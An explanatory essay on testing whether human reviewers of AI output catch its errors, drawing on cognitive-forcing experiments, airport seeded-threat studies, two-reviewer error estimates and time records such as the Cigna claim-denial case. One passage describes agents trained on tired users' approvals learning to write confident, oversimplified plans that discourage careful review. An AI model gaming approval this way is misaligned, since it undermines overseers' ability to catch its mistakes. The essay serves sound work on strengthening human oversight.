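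Half the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think about a decision before they can rely on a suggestion. It didn't help, and on the last ten sounds these participants got 52% right in their final answers, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. That gap could be due to chance, but the published averages are consistent with anything from a loss of about 27 percentage points to a gain of about 2, which leaves little room for a benefit.

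The doctors' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so they could still judge the sounds. But they then abandoned some correct answers because the AI disagreed. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors began to doubt themselves sooner than they doubted the AI. A hospital that tested these doctors without the AI would have missed the problem.

The experiment was harsher than most real failures because the AI got worse quickly and the doctors had no patient to examine. But they also had no other patients waiting, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice.

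Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. People with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. When the AI was at its best, the doctors using it were less accurate than the AI alone. After it got worse, they were less accurate than they had been without it. An organisation therefore needs to know how accurate the AI is alone and how accurate its reviewers are without it.

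### When judging first does help

Cognitive forcing worked better in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows the results when the AI was wrong.

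| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

On meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing it, but people without any AI still did much better. Across all meals, including those the AI got right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. People tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

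The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain their results. People could easily confirm the AI's mistakes about meals, because they could see the ingredient it had overlooked in the picture. But a doctor who is unsure about a heart murmur can replay the recording and remain just as unsure. The doctors had also read that their AI was 96% accurate, which gave them a reason to defer to it. Buçinca and colleagues also combined three kinds of forcing, only one of which made people decide first.

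If ease of checking matters most, judging first could help a manager review a plan. Before opening the agent's plan, the manager could write down that the company must test its backup before deleting anything, and then check the plan's dates against that requirement. Neither experiment tested this.

### Seeded errors at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Their software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the security officer presses the alarm button, the software reveals that the threat was fake, and the officer checks the bag again without the added image. The software records every hit and miss. Under EU rules, officers who score too low need more training.

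The scores seem to measure a real skill. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport. Officers with better scores were also more likely to stop people the airport sent through security with real prohibited items.

But measuring one person takes a lot of fake threats. The researchers calculated *reliability*, the share of the differences between officers' scores that comes from real differences in ability instead of luck. It took about 100 fake threats per officer to reach 0.7, the usual minimum. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the officer. If a test has reliability *r*, making it *k* times as long gives

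new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes almost four times as many fake threats, or about 390.

Few reviewers of AI reports handle enough work to be assessed individually with seeded errors. Someone who reviews ten reports a week, with a seeded error in one of every twenty, would see about 25 such errors a year and need four years to reach 100. A company could learn much sooner how well a whole team performs by combining its members' results.

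Suppose a team catches 14 of 20 seeded errors. Its estimated detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 86%, so the organisation can't yet tell whether its reviewers miss about half the errors or one in seven. If the team caught 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%.

Seeded errors can also show when reviewers tire. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which busy airport officers began to miss more fake threats after ten minutes.

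### How seeding can mislead or do harm

An officer who misses a fake gun puts no one at risk, because the gun was never in the bag. But if a manager misses an error seeded in a migration plan and approves the plan, the agent may carry out the faulty step. The company therefore needs software that holds every seeded plan after approval and restores the correct version. A mistake in that software could cause the accident the review was supposed to prevent.

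Seeding errors in copies of old plans is safer, because the company can discard the copies after the test. But reviewing twenty 8,000-word plans, at 40 minutes each and $60 an hour, would cost $800. Seeding errors in current plans adds less reading, but a reviewer who finds the seeded error may stop looking and miss a real one.

Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), airport officers rated 34% of the fake threats as badly placed or unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers could learn to spot such fakes instead of real threats. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025), by the same researchers, found visual flaws in about one in six images, but these had only a small effect on detection.

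The choice of seeded errors matters too. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for two letters that rarely appeared. Adding searches that always contained one of the letters helped people find that letter, but not the other. A company that seeds only wrong totals may therefore get reviewers who are good at finding wrong totals. Their scores on the seeded errors would rise even if they still missed steps in the wrong order.

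Reviewers who expect seeded errors may also reject sound work more often. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had people look for simulated tumours. Either two people checked each image, or one person checked it among many extra images that all contained a tumour. The extra images led people to find more tumours but also to report more that weren't there, so their ability to distinguish images with tumours from images without them was about the same. An organisation should therefore count the sound outputs its reviewers reject as well as the seeded errors they catch.

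Finally, seeding errors makes faulty outputs more common. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so the test may overestimate how well reviewers do once the seeding stops.

### Comparing two independent reviewers

An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss without planting any. Two people review the same long report separately, and the organisation compares the errors they find. Suppose Ana finds 12 real errors and Ben finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. Ben found half of Ana's errors, so his 10 are probably about half of all the errors in the report, which suggests a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so they probably missed about 4. The estimate will be too low if the same errors are hard for both reviewers to spot.

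Ben found 6 of Ana's 12 errors, or half of them. If he also found half of all the errors in the report, there must be 20, since he found 10. In general,

estimated total = (Ana's errors × Ben's errors) / errors in common = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

This calculation assumes that Ben is as likely to find an error Ana missed as one she found, but some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose the report has 30 errors, 10 of which depend on technical knowledge that neither reviewer has. Among the other 20, Ana finds 12, Ben finds 10, and they have 6 in common. The calculation still gives a total of 20 errors, which would leave 4 to find, when 14 actually remain. Smaller differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low, because both reviewers find the easy errors, which increases the overlap.

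Chen and Howe cite earlier experiments in which, when one person missed a target, a second person often missed it too. The overlap will also be too large if the reviewers discuss the report or start from the same AI summary. It will be too small, and the estimate too high, if Ana concentrates on the first half and Ben on the second.

The result is also imprecise when the numbers are small. With 8 errors in common, the estimated total would be 15, and with 4 it would be 30. The method suits long reports with many errors better than a plan with one disastrous mistake. It also doubles the reviewing time. Still, if the method estimates that many errors remain, a company has good reason to worry, because the true number is probably higher.

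### What time records can show

Time records are easy to keep and can reveal reviews that were too fast to be real. According to internal documents described by ProPublica, doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One of the company's former doctors said that signing off a batch of 50 denials took about ten seconds.

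Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply, Cigna says that the software compares the treatment code with the diagnosis code and doesn't use AI. The software covers about 50 cheap tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna says that its doctors review the claims whose codes don't match, and that a patient's own doctor can correct the code or appeal.

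The dispute is still in court. In 2025 a judge let part of a proposed class action proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*. In August 2026 both sides proposed, in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*, allowing until March 2027 for arguments about whether the case can be a class action.

If the figure of 1.2 seconds is right, the doctors can't have read patients' records before denying most of these claims. The figure doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because matching the codes may often have given the right answer, though in those cases the doctor's signature added nothing.

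Counting successful appeals wouldn't have been enough to show whether Cigna's reviewers were catching errors. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, according to a company document that ProPublica saw. One patient appealed over a $350 vitamin D test, but another Cigna doctor rejected the appeal, and the patient won only after an outside doctor reviewed the case.

A company can use time records in the same way to find some AI-written plans that were approved without proper review, but the records can't confirm that a review was meaningful. Someone who approves 8,000 words in three minutes would have had to read about 2,700 words a minute, more than ten times the normal speed. But a long review may only mean that the plan stayed open during lunch or, as with the programmers who fixed hidden defects, that repairs took time.

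### Does overseeing agents wear down reviewers' skills?

A reviewer who passes a test today may do worse after a year of approving an agent's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. Reviewers need to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it, and they get less practice at all three when an agent does the work. This leaves them least prepared for the rare, unfamiliar problems where their judgment matters most. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation".

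They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to write confident, oversimplified plans, which would make careful review less likely.

The evidence cited for this argument includes studies in which people lost skills or thought less critically when they relied on automation, a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, and developers' accounts of feeling detached from the code they review. This makes the argument plausible, but writing an essay with AI isn't the same as reviewing an agent's work. None of the cited evidence comes from tracking reviewers for months and measuring how many known errors they catch. The heart-sound experiment with doctors also shows that reviewers can fail while their skills are intact.

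Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- *People will adapt, as they did to search engines.* They reply that a search engine only gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions. Agents may also change too quickly for people to adapt.
- *Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.* They agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that people need attention and judgment to use them. Tools also can't give an exhausted reviewer a break.
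- *Well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.* They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training AI on the preferences of inattentive users could make the problem worse.

The reply about adaptation is the weakest because it depends on how quickly people learn, which a company could measure. The programmers in the coding experiment caught many more defects after feedback on only three tasks.

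Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at important moments. An agent could make reviewers record their own view before seeing its recommendation, or ask them, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" It could also require explicit verification before a step with serious consequences. Mitchell and colleagues would save these interruptions for decisions that need human judgment, to avoid causing approval fatigue.

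They want employers to provide breaks, share long tasks between people and rotate reviewers between work with and without AI. Training would cover how to recognise likely errors and one's own fatigue, and would include regular practice at doing the job without AI. Employers would also stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve, and would not let people review work if they benefit from its approval.

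They haven't tested these measures together. They rely on Buçinca and colleagues' results to support recording a view first, but the heart-sound experiment is a reason to doubt that this always works. Unaided practice has a more certain benefit, since it shows the employer how well people do without the AI. The company in the migration example could have its manager plan a small migration alone each year, and compare the mistakes in that plan with those the manager misses in the agent's plans.

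They also recommend seeded errors and time records, and suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or more training when they miss a seeded error. But they warn that these checks are workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge people's performance. Buser and colleagues report that some airports already reward or penalise officers for their scores. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may try to raise their scores, for example by leaving documents open longer or rejecting anything doubtful. Reporting only team results would give them less reason to do this, and 20 seeded errors are too few to rank individual reviewers reliably anyway.
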